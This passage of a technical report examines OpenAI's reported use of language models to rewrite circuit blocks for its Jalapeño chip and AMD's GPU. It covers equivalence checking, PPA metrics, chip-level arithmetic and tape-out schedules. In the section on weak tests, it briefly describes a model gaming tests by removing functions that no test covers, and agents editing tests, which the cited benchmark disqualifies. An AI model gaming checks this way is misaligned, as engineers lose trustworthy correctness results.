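On the other hand, OpenAI controlled the whole design. If a multiplier finished a cycle early, OpenAI's engineers could change the circuits around it to use the spare cycle. AMD's blocks have to fit into an existing GPU, where such a change could affect many neighbouring circuits. o3-mini was also far weaker than the models OpenAI had by the summer of 2026, so its results are a poor guide to what later models can do.

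### What the finished chip confirmed

OpenAI (2026) announced in June that engineering samples of the Jalapeño chip were running AI models in the laboratory at the frequency and power planned for production. One of the models was GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, which OpenAI serves to its users. Shan and colleagues later visited the laboratory and tested the chip with InferenceX, a public benchmark for AI hardware.

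OpenAI reports that bring-up confirmed the models' circuit changes, according to 凤凰网. This testing would have exposed a rewritten multiplier that was too slow for the clock or often gave wrong results. It provides real evidence because it uses the finished chip, while simulation and timing analysis rely on models of the transistors and wires. But running a few AI models on the chip can easily miss errors that occur only with a very rare combination of inputs. Engineers rely mainly on the checks before tape-out to find those.

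The savings of 15%, 13% and 10% come from comparing two versions of a design. OpenAI manufactured only one of them, so bring-up did not measure the savings. This matters little for area, which the design files determine. It matters more for power, because laboratory readings can't show a saving without a second chip containing the old circuits for comparison.

The measurements OpenAI published in August are for the whole chip. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts but stayed at or below 550 in sustained use. At peak throughput, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison, with the ratios calculated from each chip's rated power. OpenAI attributes the advantage to designing the chip, memory, network and software together, in particular to keeping a model's data close to the circuits that use it. The smaller adders and multipliers contributed something,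 but OpenAI has not published a separate measurement of their share.

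## How is a rewritten circuit checked before it goes into a chip?

Webindia123 reports that Synopsys tools checked the behaviour, power, performance and area of AMD's rewritten circuits. OpenAI has not published which checks the tools ran. According to 雷峰网, it also has not published how the tools related the registers in the old version to those in the new one.

Besides the simulator VCS, Synopsys sells tools for formal proofs, two of which are listed in its *What is Equivalence Checking*. Formality proves whether two versions of a design are equivalent. VC Formal has a separate application for sequential equivalence, the kind of proof needed when a rewrite changes the registers. Synopsys reported in July 2026 that AMD used VC Formal on its MI455X GPU, but that doesn't show which tools anyone used on the models' rewrites.

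### Simulation

A simulator runs the old and new versions on the same inputs and compares the outputs. It works on designs of any size, and engineers can reuse the tests they wrote for the old block. But they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A circuit with registers also has to work for every order in which the inputs can arrive.

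The tests themselves may be weak. Bhadra (2026), in *GateTruth*, put small faults into working circuits, such as an inverted comparison or a missing reset, and counted how many the test code caught. The circuits came from RTLLM v2.0, a widely used public benchmark for model-written RTL. For 72% of the 46 designs, the tests caught fewer than 95% of the faults. For three designs they caught none, and in two of those three the undetected faults included an inverted main output. (Some injected faults change nothing that a test could observe, so even good tests may score below 100%.)

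AMD's tests for a flagship GPU are surely far more thorough than those of a free benchmark, but weak tests are a particular problem when a model searches for smaller circuits, because it can easily save area by removing a function that no test covers. Bhadra therefore gives a design no credit for power, performance and area (PPA) until it has passed every correctness check, and disqualifies an agent that edits the tests.

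Formal equivalence checking proves that two versions of a circuit match for all inputs, rather than testing a sample of them. *RTL2RTL Formal Equivalence* (2014) describes its use on an Intel graphics design, for changes ranging from simple pipeline optimizations to moving logic around. According to the paper's poster version, a 45-minute proof on one machine replaced a weekly simulation run that had taken five days.

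### Combinational equivalence checking

The simplest formal method pairs each register in the old version with one in the new version. The tool then searches for a combination of inputs and register values that would give the two registers in any pair different next values, or give the two circuits different outputs. If no such combination exists and the paired registers start out equal, they stay equal in every later cycle.

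Baumgartner, Mony and colleagues describe practice at IBM in *Scalable Sequential Equivalence Checking across Arbitrary Design Transformations* (2006). They write that the method works even on whole chips, because each of these problems involves only the logic between registers. The method suits a rewrite that builds an adder differently but doesn't change the registers around it.

The method fails when a rewrite changes what the registers hold. For example, Cornell's four-stage incrementer and the version that adds four at the end can give identical outputs, but the tool would report a mismatch if it paired their registers.

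Combinational checking would also reject the smaller circuit for recognizing 9 in the counter that runs from 0 to 9, because the check ignores which values the counter can reach. It can therefore reject a correct rewrite, but it won't accept a wrong one if the registers in both circuits start with the same values.

Without a better way to check the change, engineers who moved registers had to rerun the full set of functional tests. Baumgartner and colleagues write that design teams sometimes kept an inefficient circuit instead, to avoid introducing a bug late in the project. This may be one reason a mature block can still be improved.

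### Sequential equivalence checking

In *Sequential Equivalence Check beyond Clock Gating Verification*, Feng, Chen and Li define two designs as sequentially equivalent if, from valid starting states and with the same inputs, they produce the same outputs in every clock cycle. The definition doesn't require their internal registers to match.

The incrementer is small enough to prove by hand. Let a₁ to a₄ be the registers of the original and b₁ to b₄ those of the new version. The proof needs a relation between the two sets:

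a₁ = b₁, a₂ = b₂ + 1, a₃ = b₃ + 2, a₄ = b₄ + 3.

1. The relation has to hold after reset. With the original registers at 0, the new ones need the starting values 0, 255, 254 and 253.
2. If the relation holds in one cycle, it has to hold in the next, whatever the input. Both first registers store the same input. The register a₂ takes the value a₁ + 1, while b₂ takes the value b₁. Since a₁ and b₁ were equal, a₂ is again one more than b₂. The other two pairs work the same way.
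3. The relation has to make the outputs equal. The original outputs a₄ + 1 and the new version outputs b₄ + 4, which are the same number when a₄ = b₄ + 3.

The outputs therefore match for input sequences of any length. If a designer resets all the new registers to 0 instead, the first step fails. For the counter, the relation also has to include that the value stays between 0 and 9, which is true at reset and remains true after each count.

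In a large block, finding the relation is the hard part. IBM's tool starts by guessing which signals in the two designs are equivalent, partly from simulation. It then tries to prove the guesses together, drops the ones that fail and repeats. Testa, Marakkalage and colleagues made such proofs faster by having the synthesis tool pass on information about its changes (*Enabling Scalable Sequential Synthesis and Formal Verification in an Industrial Flow*). A language model could provide similar hints about its own rewrite. A wrong hint would do little harm as long as the tool had to prove it too.

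### When the proof doesn't finish

A sequential check can end in a proof, a counterexample or no result. Testa and colleagues call the last outcome "inconclusive", which means only that the problem was too complex for the tool or the time available. Even a block with 100 one-bit registers has up to 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

Size is a poor guide to the difficulty, as three redesigns at IBM show:

| Redesigned unit | Registers before | Registers after | Time for the proof |
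|---|---|---|---|
| Vector and scalar unit | 82,151 | 82,165 | 1 h 25 min |
| Instruction unit | 132,081 | 109,493 | 40 min |
| 64-bit multiplier | 1,623 | 2,145 | 6 h 8 min |

The multiplier was by far the smallest unit but took the longest to verify. Its designers had moved the pipeline registers and changed how the circuit handled signs when adding up the rows, as a model might. These times come from 2006, and today's computers and tools are much faster. Multipliers are still hard to verify, though, because the tool has to relate two very different networks of adders.

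Checking only a limited number of cycles takes less computation. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for model-written RTL, checks up to 30 cycles, so it can miss bugs that appear only later. For example, an error that occurs when a 16-bit counter overflows would first show up after 65,536 cycles.

*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that turn networks of gates back into readable RTL, with a formal checker that has to prove each piece correct. If a proof fails, the agent receives a counterexample and can retry up to twice. If the retries also fail, the original gates stay in place, so a mistake by the model makes the result less compact but never incorrect. The final sequential proofs took a median of two seconds and a maximum of 251, but requiring them limited the size of the designs.

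Even a complete proof shows only that the new circuit behaves like the old one, so any bug in the old RTL remains. The proof also covers only the RTL, not the gates built from it. IBM used sequential checks to compare the old and new RTL, then combinational checks to compare the RTL with the finished network of gates.

### Early results and stalled receivers

Strict sequential equivalence rules out any change in latency. Suppose a multiplier delivers its result after two cycles and a rewrite, like the one for Jalapeño, reduces this to one. Three multiplications enter in a row:

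| Clock cycle | Numbers entering | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 5 | – | – |
| 2 | 4 × 6 | – | 15 |
| 3 | 2 × 7 | 15 | 24 |
| 4 | – | 24 | 14 |

A neighbouring circuit built for the old timing still takes the output in cycle 3 as the first result, so it gets 24 instead of 15, even though the new multiplier's arithmetic is correct. A test that holds one pair of input numbers steady would miss the problem, because the output in cycle 3 would still be 15.

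Engineers can compare such circuits by transaction, matching the result of each operation instead of the outputs in each cycle. The new multiplier passes that check, but the neighbouring circuit still has to change to work with the new timing. Engineers can avoid that change by adding a register at the multiplier's output, which restores the old timing but gives up the shorter latency and some of the saved area. If they change the neighbouring circuit instead, they can check both circuits together as one larger block. Baumgartner and colleagues did this with the instruction unit, whose interface had changed.

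Removing a register can also lose data. Many blocks use two signals to control when data is passed. The sender sets "valid" to 1 when it has a value to deliver, and the receiver sets "ready" to 1 when it can accept one. The value moves only in a clock cycle when both are 1.

Suppose a block has two registers in a row, and the stall signal reaches the circuit feeding it one cycle late. If the receiver stalls while value A is in the second register, value B is already on its way and goes into the first. When the receiver is ready again, it gets A and then B. If a rewrite has removed one register, B overwrites A before the receiver gets it. 雷峰网 notes that tests with a continuous flow of data may still pass, because the missing register matters only during a stall.

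A formal check can find this error if the engineers let the ready signal vary. If they assumed that the receiver was always ready, the tool could prove that the two versions deliver the same values, but the chip would still lose data the first time the receiver stalled. Engineers have to specify which input sequences are permitted, for instance by excluding invalid instruction codes, and Baumgartner and colleagues advise verifying these assumptions separately.

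### Reordered floating-point addition

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, reordering a sum can make a whole term disappear:

(10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1

10⁸ + (−10⁸ + 1) = 0

The format stores 24 significant bits, so near 100 million the numbers it can store are 8 apart. The exact value of −10⁸ + 1 is −99,999,999, but the circuit rounds it to −100,000,000, so the 1 is lost before the second addition.

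An equivalence checker that compares every output bit would reject a rewrite that changed the order in this way, but simulation might miss the change if the tests used only small whole numbers. The format stores every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, so those tests would give the same results in either order.

A circuit can add numbers in any order without changing the result if it keeps all the bits internally and rounds only once at the end. A company could also decide that its AI software tolerates small rounding differences, but it would then need to prove a limit on the error instead of equivalence. OpenAI says that the AMD rewrites preserved the original behaviour, so they are unlikely to include changes that alter rounding.

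### Correct circuits that perform worse

A rewrite that passes the behaviour check still has to improve PPA (power, performance and area). AMD's rules for accepting a rewrite are not public, but Chang, Kim and Shin (2026) give theirs in full in *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating*. They had Claude Sonnet 5.5 add clock gating, which stops the clock signal to registers that don't need a new value. Each rewrite first had to pass a sequential equivalence check. After synthesis, it had to use less power than the last accepted version, take up at most 10% more area than the original and meet its clock target.

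Power fell by 23.6% on average across five open-source designs, but the saving depended heavily on the workload. For an encryption circuit, rewrites aimed at idle periods saved 59% at idle, while those aimed at full load saved 23% at full load. One version of a memory-card controller passed the timing check after synthesis, but once the tools had built the clock tree, it was 4 picoseconds too slow in the worst of three runs.

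None of these measurements would show that a processor needs more clock cycles to finish a program. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) reports such a case in a CPU that language-model agents developed under human supervision. The agents turned a very simple core into one that handles up to three instructions per cycle and can run them out of order. They tested versions on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, using CoreMark, a standard test program that repeats the same work many times.

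One version had a new branch predictor, which guesses which instructions the program will need next. The version took fewer cycles than its predecessor over 10 CoreMark iterations, but 9.98% more over 8,000. The agent rejected it after two runs on the FPGA, and a full simulation confirmed the cycle count more than three hours later.

Another agent then measured each iteration separately. In iterations 2 through 237, the new version used 2.62% fewer cycles. At iteration 238 it suddenly became slower and stayed slower. Even a test more than twenty times as long as the first would therefore have shown an improvement.

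The cause was in a different part of the core, the load-wait predictor. An out-of-order core may read a value from memory before an earlier instruction has finished writing it, and must then repeat the read. The load-wait predictor is meant to prevent this by deciding which reads should wait. After one repeated read, it stored a setting that made the read wait for all older writes to finish. Because the read then never had to repeat, nothing triggered an update of the setting, and the waiting read kept occupying a slot that other memory instructions could have used. Clearing the setting instead of storing it removed the sudden slowdown in a simulation of 400 iterations. The agents chose a fix that needed no extra registers, and the final CPU includes it.

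A read that waits too long still returns the right value, so tests of the program's results could not have exposed the fault. Itoh and Kadomoto did not test AMD's circuits, and whether those could have the same fault depends on the unpublished checks. A rewrite can make a program take more cycles if it changes latency or the order in which a scheduler starts instructions, but not if the new block is equivalent to the old one in every cycle. If a rewrite let the clock run 3% faster but the program needed 10% more cycles, the program would take about 7% longer, even though a PPA report based on clock frequency would show a gain.

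AMD has the equipment to find such problems before manufacturing. It ran performance tests for the MI455X on emulators, and Synopsys reports that long software workloads helped engineers find bottlenecks. Neither company has disclosed whether the models' rewrites went through similar tests.

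## What does a PPA gain of up to 14% mean for a whole GPU?

The 14% is the largest gain in the AMD work, so it doesn't describe the GPU as a whole. 凤凰网 applies the figure to some designs among the GPU's key blocks and cautions that results for particular computing blocks do not mean an equal gain for an entire GPU or CPU. By contrast, the headline of Ferreira's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (2026) leaves out "up to" and applies the 14% to the whole design.

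OpenAI has not published the average gain, which could be much lower than the maximum. For comparison, *PipeRTL* (2026) describes a compiler that moves pipeline registers without a language model, and tests it on ten blocks. After synthesis, the best block had 13.9% less cell area, but the average saving was 5.4%, and three blocks saved less than 0.3%. AMD's results may be more even, but "up to 14%" would also fit a spread like this one.

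### Three quantities in one percentage

Since OpenAI did not separate power, performance and area (PPA), the 14% could be a gain in one of them or in a score that combines all three. OpenAI has published no formula for such a score. One possible formula is

score = performance / (power × area).

Very different rewrites could raise this score by 14%:

| Rewrite | Performance | Power | Area | Score |
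|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, otherwise the same | unchanged | unchanged | −12.3% | +14% |
| Slightly better in every respect | +4.5% | −4.3% | −4.3% | +14% |
| Slower but much smaller | −5% | unchanged | −16.7% | +14% |

These are illustrations, and nothing indicates that OpenAI used this formula. In the top row, dividing by 0.877 gives 1.14. In the middle row, each quantity improves by a factor of about 1.045, and 1.045³ is also 1.14. The rewrite in the bottom row scores the same even though the block is slower. If that block contained the critical path, the rewrite would slow down every circuit on the same clock.

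If a block's delay, power and area all fell by 14%, the score would rise by 57%, because 1 / 0.86³ is 1.57. A 14% gain in the score is therefore a much smaller improvement than a 14% cut in all three quantities.

Other formulas rank the same rewrites differently. *PRISM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rewrite RTL and scores each rewrite by adding its relative savings in area, power and delay. With this formula, the three rewrites in the table no longer tie. The one with small gains everywhere gets 12.9%, the smaller block 12.3% and the slower one 11.4%. Averaging the three savings instead would give each rewrite about 4%.

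Abdollahi and colleagues use the sum only to train a model that predicts which rewrites are worth synthesizing. For the results, they keep every "non-dominated" version, meaning that no other version is at least as good in all three quantities and better in at least one. They argue against reducing PPA to a single number, because a designer who needs speed will choose a different version from one who needs a small circuit.

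The choice of measure can greatly change the headline gain. From the same ten blocks, *PipeRTL* could have reported gains of up to 6.6% in delay, 13.9% in area or 19.4% in dynamic (switching) power. Measured by performance / (power × area), the best block would have improved by 36%. The average savings of 2.1% in delay, 6.6% in dynamic power and 5.4% in area would together raise that score by about 16%.

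Reporting only the most improved measure can hide a failure. In one experiment, the *PipeRTL* compiler rewrote Gemmini, an open-source AI accelerator, without regard to timing. The new version used 24% less dynamic power and 13% less area, but its critical path delay grew from 779 to 1,473 picoseconds, so it missed its clock target by a wide margin.

### From a block to the whole chip

Suppose for now that the 14% is a saving in area. A chip's area is the sum of the areas of its parts, so the saving on the whole chip is

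chip saving = s₁ × r₁ + s₂ × r₂ + …,

where s is a block's share of the chip's area and r is the fraction by which that block shrinks. A block that holds 10% of the area and shrinks by 14% saves 0.10 × 0.14 = 1.4% of the chip. If the models had rewritten blocks covering half of the chip and saved 5% on average, the chip would shrink by 2.5%. To save 14% of the chip, they would have had to shrink everything on it by an average of 14%, including the memories and the analog circuits that connect it to other chips.

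The blocks that improve most may also be small. The following table treats the ten blocks from *PipeRTL* as if they made up one imaginary chip:

| Block | Share of the combined area | Saving in the block | Saving on the imaginary chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache | 41.6% | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| Gemmini (AI accelerator) | 26.6% | 8.8% | 2.34% |
| Conv2D (convolution) | 11.7% | 3.2% | 0.38% |
| GEMM (matrix multiplication) | 6.8% | 11.7% | 0.79% |
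| CSR (control and status registers) | 4.5% | 13.9% | 0.63% |
| The other five blocks | 8.8% | 2.3% | 0.20% |

The imaginary chip shrinks by about 4.4%. The block with the largest percentage reduction contributes only a seventh of that because it is small, while the largest block hardly changes. AMD's GPU will have a different mix of blocks, but calculating the effect on it also requires each block's size and percentage reduction.

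Even then, a smaller block saves space on the chip only if engineers move something else into the gap. If the neighbouring blocks are already fixed in place, the gap may stay empty. On a chip with 304 compute units, like AMD's Instinct MI300X, 1.4% of the area would leave room for four more units at most.

The same formula works for power, with each block's share of the power in place of its share of the area. The two shares can differ a lot. If a block takes up 5% of the chip's area and uses 20% of its power, reducing the block's area and power by 14% each would save 0.7% of the chip's area and 2.8% of its power. A block's share of the power also depends on what the GPU is doing. A circuit for multiplying matrices may use much of the power while the GPU trains an AI model and very little while the GPU waits for data.

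Clock speed depends only on the critical path, so it doesn't add up in this way. Suppose the slowest paths in three blocks take 500, 480 and 450 picoseconds. If a rewrite shortens the first path by 14%, to 430 picoseconds, that block alone could run at a 16% faster clock. But the 480-picosecond path is now the slowest on the chip, so the chip's clock can run only 4% faster. Shortening the 450-picosecond path by 14% instead would not speed up the clock, although the engineers could use the spare time to save area or power.

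A rewrite can also raise a block's throughput without changing the clock. The benefit then depends on how much of a program's running time the block accounts for. If that share is 30% and the block becomes 14% faster, the program speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.70 + 0.30 / 1.14) ≈ 1.04,

or about 4%. If the program was waiting for memory the whole time, it would not get any faster.

### When a small block matters more

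GPUs repeat the same circuits many times, so rewriting one circuit improves every copy. If each of the MI300X's 304 compute units contained 64 copies of a multiplier, and each copy took up 1/200,000 of the chip, the 19,456 copies would cover 9.7% of its area. Making the multiplier 14% smaller would then save about 1.4% of the chip. This repetition makes arithmetic circuits attractive targets even when each is tiny. It is also why the savings in single adders and multipliers on Jalapeño could add up to 10% or more of the cell area in whole units.

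A block that exists only once can matter just as much if it contains the critical path. In the example with 500, 480 and 450 picoseconds, the slowest block might take up only 0.5% of the chip, but rewriting it would still let everything on that clock run 4% faster. The faster clock would also raise the switching power of all those circuits by 4%.

Judging the AMD result would take more than a list of block names. The number of copies of each block and the timing slack on its slowest path can matter more than the block's size.

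### From the synthesis estimate to the layout

The percentage for a block can change again once place and route fixes the positions of the cells and wires. *CU-3D* (2026) reports that cells caused 64% of the delay on the 20 slowest paths in a finished layout of Rocket, an open-source processor core, and wires caused 36%.

Suppose a rewrite cuts the cell delay on such a path by 14%. If the wire delay stays the same, the whole path becomes 9% faster. If the new arrangement of cells increases the wire delay by 20%, the path improves by less than 2%.

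The tools can repair some of the damage. According to *Timing-Driven Logic Remapping with Local Physical Context* (2026), they adjust the strength of cells after placement and add buffers to carry signals along the wires. Stronger cells and extra buffers use more area and power, so the layout may meet its clock target but lose some of the savings from the rewrite. A path that seemed to have time to spare after synthesis can also become the new critical path if its wires turn out to be long.

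*PipeRTL* followed Gemmini through both steps, this time with a rewrite that respected timing:

| | After synthesis | After layout |
|---|---|---|
| Area | −8.8% | −2.1% |
| Power | −19.4% (dynamic only) | −14.4% |
| Total wire length | – | +6.6% |

The rewritten version was still better after layout, but its percentage saving in area was only about a quarter of what it had been after synthesis. The layout area is about 18 times the cell area reported after synthesis, so the two steps used different scales and the comparison is rough. The longer wires may explain some of the loss.

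A gain can also grow during layout. Synthesis usually assumes the clock reaches all registers without a network to carry it. A rewrite that removes registers allows a smaller clock tree, but this saving appears only once the layout tool has built the tree. A smaller block may also need shorter wires, which have less capacitance to charge.

The synthesis tool's settings also matter. The *PipeRTL* compiler saved 7.4% of the cache's area with retiming switched off, but only 0.1% with it on, because the synthesis tool could then achieve nearly the same result from the original code. For Gemmini, the saving rose from 0.7% without retiming to 8.8% with it. AMD's engineers would need to measure a rewrite with the settings they use for the real product to know how much it helps.

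Early estimates can even put the candidates in the wrong order. *PPAPlace* (Chen, 2026) compared ten circuits at four stages of the design process and found that timing estimates made before routing predicted the final ranking poorly. Estimates became much more useful after global routing, which plans a rough route for each wire. The paper studied circuit placement rather than rewritten RTL, but a model that keeps only the version with the best synthesis result could also pick the wrong one.

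*See it to Place it* (2026) reports that a full layout run can take weeks for a realistic design, though a single block takes less time than a whole chip. OpenAI and AMD therefore probably did not lay out every version they tried.

Neither company has said at what stage they measured the 14% gain. AMD must have layout figures for the changes it sent to the factory, but it is unclear whether those changes include the block with the 14% gain.

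### "A year of progress" in under five months

OpenAI described the GPU gains as roughly a year of progress in less than five months, according to Webindia123. Twelve months of progress in five is 2.4 times the usual rate, and the ratio rises if the period was shorter. Brockman called it an "additional" year, which could mean that AMD's engineers also made their normal five months of progress on the same blocks. The total would then be 17 months of progress in five, or 3.4 times the usual rate.

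The ratio is only as accurate as the estimate of a normal year's improvement. OpenAI has not published how much AMD usually improves these blocks in a year, or how many engineers work on them. A block that two people maintain part-time improves more slowly than one with a full team, so a model could more easily beat that block's usual rate.

AMD's published figures for gains between generations cover complete systems. AMD estimates that the energy efficiency of its AI racks quadrupled between 2024 and mid-2026, and it aims for a 20-fold gain by 2030. If the quadrupling took two years, efficiency doubled each year. AMD says this pace is more than twice the historical trend, which implies that efficiency previously grew by at most about 41% a year.

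By that measure, a 14% improvement equals a little over two months of progress at a rate of doubling every year, or four and a half months at 41% a year. Both figures overstate the result, because they compare the best gain on a block with the gain on an entire rack.

The comparison isn't like for like, because AMD's figure includes new manufacturing processes, new architectures, faster memory and better connections between chips, and AMD modelled part of it because it did not yet have final measurements. The comparison still shows that the models cannot have produced a year's worth of AMD's overall progress. The "year" in OpenAI's statement has to mean a year of refining existing blocks, with the manufacturing process and the rest of the system unchanged.

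On that narrower reading, the claim is plausible. A 14% improvement equals about seven successive gains of 2%, or thirteen of 1%, and 雷峰网 considers even one such gain hard work on a mature design. If AMD's engineers normally achieve one such gain on a block every month or two, the best result equals about a year of their work. For blocks that improved by only 3% or 4%, a year would be an overestimate.

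The faster rate may not last either, because the models probably found many of the easier changes first, and each accepted rewrite becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If it did last, a gain of 14% in five months would compound to 37% in a year. A stronger model might keep up the pace for a while, and a few more rounds on the same blocks would show whether it can.

A summary line in Ferreira's article describes a year's worth of "chip development" condensed into under five months, which is broader than what OpenAI reported. Chip development also includes planning the architecture, verifying the whole design, laying it out, manufacturing it and testing the first samples. Better blocks do not shorten those steps, and new versions of old blocks need some extra checking. AMD may therefore end up with a better GPU but the same release date.

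## How did some changes reach a design sent for manufacturing while others wait?

AMD included some of the model-written GPU changes in a recent design it sent for manufacturing and added others to its production design files for future versions, according to Webindia123's report on OpenAI's announcement. 凤凰网 reports the same. The product, the date AMD sent the design and the number of changes in each group are not public.

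The changes in the first group were in the design AMD sent for manufacturing, so its engineers must have synthesized them, laid them out and checked them before tape-out, when the finished layout goes to the factory. Nobody can add a rewritten multiplier to a chip that has already been made.

AMD has not described how it organizes its production design files, but chip companies generally keep RTL in a shared store, as software companies do with source code. When a product approaches tape-out, the point at which its design is sent for manufacturing, its team works on a separate copy and restricts changes to it. Work for later products continues in the main version, and a change accepted there goes into every later design that uses the block unless someone removes it. Removing a change takes little work at that stage but requires a new manufacturing run after tape-out, so the changes AMD sent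 to the factory are better evidence of its confidence than those it has stored for later.

A "design" may be only part of a product. Large GPUs contain several dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and each kind of die has its own tape-out. Companies also send test chips to the factory. A single generation can include several versions. For example, AMD was preparing both a standard MI450 series and a custom GPU for Meta based on it (AMD, 2026).

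### The RTL freeze

Neither company has explained why some changes went to the factory and others didn't. General practice in the industry suggests some likely reasons.

Chip teams usually settle a design's features first, then the interfaces between blocks, and finally the RTL. After this last step, the RTL freeze, an engineer needs special approval to change the code, and usually a bug to justify the change. On a large processor, the freeze comes months before tape-out because layout, timing repairs and final checks take that long.

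Suppose a rewritten block needs one week for synthesis and equivalence checking, two weeks for layout and timing, and three weeks for another round of checks on the whole chip. The team can fit these six weeks of work into the schedule if it accepts the change twelve weeks before tape-out, but accepting it two weeks before would delay tape-out by four weeks.

A delay like that can be very expensive. Kovar (2026) reports in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that AMD's data-centre products brought in $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $650 million a week. If a new GPU accounted for a fifth of that, a four-week delay would postpone about $520 million in sales. Correcting a circuit that gives wrong answers may well be worth such a delay, but making one block a few per cent smaller is not. Late in a project, teams therefore accept repairs and turn down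 most improvements.

Even after a short rewrite, the team has to check everything it affects. A new arrangement of cells changes the delays at the edge of the block, which changes the timing of paths that continue into neighbouring blocks. It also changes how much current the block draws from the power lines and how the clock tree has to branch. Most chips also link their registers into long chains so that the factory can test them. In the sixteen-product example, moving a register boundary removed 184 one-bit registers, so the team would have to rebuild the chains that ran through them and generate new factory tests.

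Part of the work of adding a change is easier when the circuit is repeated across the chip. Engineers typically lay out a repeated circuit once and copy it, so a better multiplier in a GPU's compute unit might need one new layout instead of hundreds. But a mistake in that layout would appear in every copy.

### Engineering change orders

To fix a bug found after the freeze, teams use an engineering change order (ECO), a small edit to an otherwise finished design. For example, a queue might signal that it is ready one cycle too early, and the repair might take one register and a few gates. Synthesizing the whole block again could rearrange thousands of cells and undo weeks of timing work, so engineers edit the netlist directly, fit the new cells into gaps in the layout and reroute a few wires. They also make the same correction in the RTL and prove that it matches the edited netlist.

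Designers can make an ECO even after the factory has made the chip's lower layers, which contain the transistors. They scatter spare cells across the layout for this purpose. To repair a fault, they connect some of these cells by changing only the upper layers, which contain the wires. The factory can then keep using its existing patterns for the transistors.

This method is a poor fit for most optimizations. A multiplier that is 15% smaller, like the one for Jalapeño, may differ from the old version in most of its cells, and there would not be enough spare cells to build it. Even a rewrite that only disconnected some gates would save no area, because the gates would remain on the silicon, where they would stop switching but still leak current. To save area, a change has to be in the design before the team finishes the layout.

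### Which changes can enter late

How late a change can enter depends mainly on how much of the surrounding design it affects:

| Change to a block | Work to repeat | Latest practical time |
|---|---|---|
| Different arithmetic between the same registers | Combinational check, layout of the block | Shortly before the RTL freeze |
| Registers moved, latency unchanged | Sequential check, layout, clock tree, factory tests | Some weeks earlier |
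| Shorter latency | All of the above, plus the neighbouring circuits and their tests | Early in the design, otherwise the next version |
| Smaller outline, with other circuits moved into the gap | Floorplan and layout of the whole area | Before the floorplan is fixed, otherwise the next version |

By this reasoning, the changes in the taped-out design were probably rewrites that did not change the blocks' interfaces or timing in cycles. The schedule also suggests this, because the whole GPU effort took less than five months and AMD had even less time to check, lay out and sign off each change. If the design was still far from its freeze when the work began, AMD could have accepted more ambitious changes.

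The changes that wait may be just as good. The models may have found them after the design freeze, or they may belong to blocks that aren't in the design sent for manufacturing. Some may offer larger gains that depend on changes to neighbouring circuits, which are easier to make at the start of a new version.

### From tape-out to volume production

The durations below are rough figures for chips made with the most advanced processes.

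1. **Masks.** The factory makes a set of patterned plates, called masks, with which it prints the layers of the chip. An advanced chip needs around 80 or more, and a full set can cost tens of millions of dollars. Making them takes several weeks, but the factory can begin with the lower layers before the masks for the upper ones are ready.
2. **Wafer processing.** The factory builds up the chips layer by layer on a disc of silicon, the wafer. A common rule of thumb is 1 to 1.5 days per mask, so 80 masks take about 80 to 120 days. Factories can move the first wafers of a new design ahead of others.
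3. **Packaging.** Workers and machines test the dies, cut them apart and mount the good ones in a package, which takes several weeks. The packaging methods that AMD (2026) uses for its data-centre chips include SoIC-X, which stacks dies, and CoWoS-L, which connects them side by side.
4. **Bring-up.** Engineers apply power, start the clock and run simple programs, then larger ones. The first results can come within days.
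5. **Validation and samples.** Over several months, the company tests the chip at different temperatures and voltages and with real software. Selected customers receive early chips for their own tests.
6. **Volume production.** The factory increases its output over several quarters.

Together, the first three steps take about four to six months. AMD prepared for the fourth while it was still designing the MI455X. Synopsys reports that emulators let AMD develop the software before it had a chip. Engineers could also save the state of an emulated GPU and restore it later, so they did not have to restart a long run each time they investigated a fault.

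The finished chip can still reveal errors that nobody found earlier, because it runs much faster than a simulation. A GPU at 2 gigahertz completes 2 billion clock cycles per second, while a simulator that runs 1,000 cycles per second would need 23 days to complete as many. A fault that occurs once in ten billion cycles would appear on the chip within seconds, but a simulation would probably never reach it.

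Sometimes software can avoid the fault, for instance by not using an affected instruction. Otherwise the company has to revise the chip. If the repair changes only the wires and the factory has set aside some partly finished wafers, revised chips can arrive in a month or two. A revision that changes the transistors repeats most of the four to six months. If a model-written circuit were faulty, restoring the old version would probably require changing the transistors, since the two versions would differ in too many cells.

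A full revision would also let AMD include some of the waiting changes. But teams usually keep revisions small, because each added change could introduce a new fault just before the product goes on sale.

### Venice and the MI455X as timelines

In April 2025 AMD announced that it had taped out Venice, its current generation of server CPUs, and brought it up on TSMC's 2-nanometre process. TechSpot took this to mean that the CCD, the die with the processor cores, had powered on and passed its first tests.

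| Date | Event | Time since the bring-up announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | AMD announces tape-out and bring-up | – |
| 21 May 2026 | AMD announces the start of the production ramp | 13 months |
| 23 July 2026 | AMD launches the product | 15 months |

AMD did not give the tape-out date. If masks, wafers and packaging took at least four months, tape-out was no later than about mid-December 2024, at least 19 months before launch. Part of that gap may reflect the factory's progress rather than AMD's, because Venice was the first high-performance computing product on the 2-nanometre process.

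The dates for AMD's GPUs suggest a faster final phase. On 24 February 2026 the MI450 series, which includes the MI455X, was in hardware and software validation and already running AI models. Mujtaba's *AMD Has Begun Sampling MI450 GPUs* reports that the first customers had received samples by AMD's first-quarter earnings call. AMD launched the MI455X on 23 July. GamesBeat's *AMD CEO says data center revenue more than doubled year-over-year* reports that the Helios racks containing it were in production in August, with the first shipments due by the end of September. The planned shipments are about seven months after the February validation, and the chips had been in the laboratory for some time before February.

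Customers still have to install the systems after launch. OpenAI expected to bring its first Helios racks online in the fourth quarter of 2026 and to deploy many more during 2027, according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026).

### When could anyone measure the new circuits?

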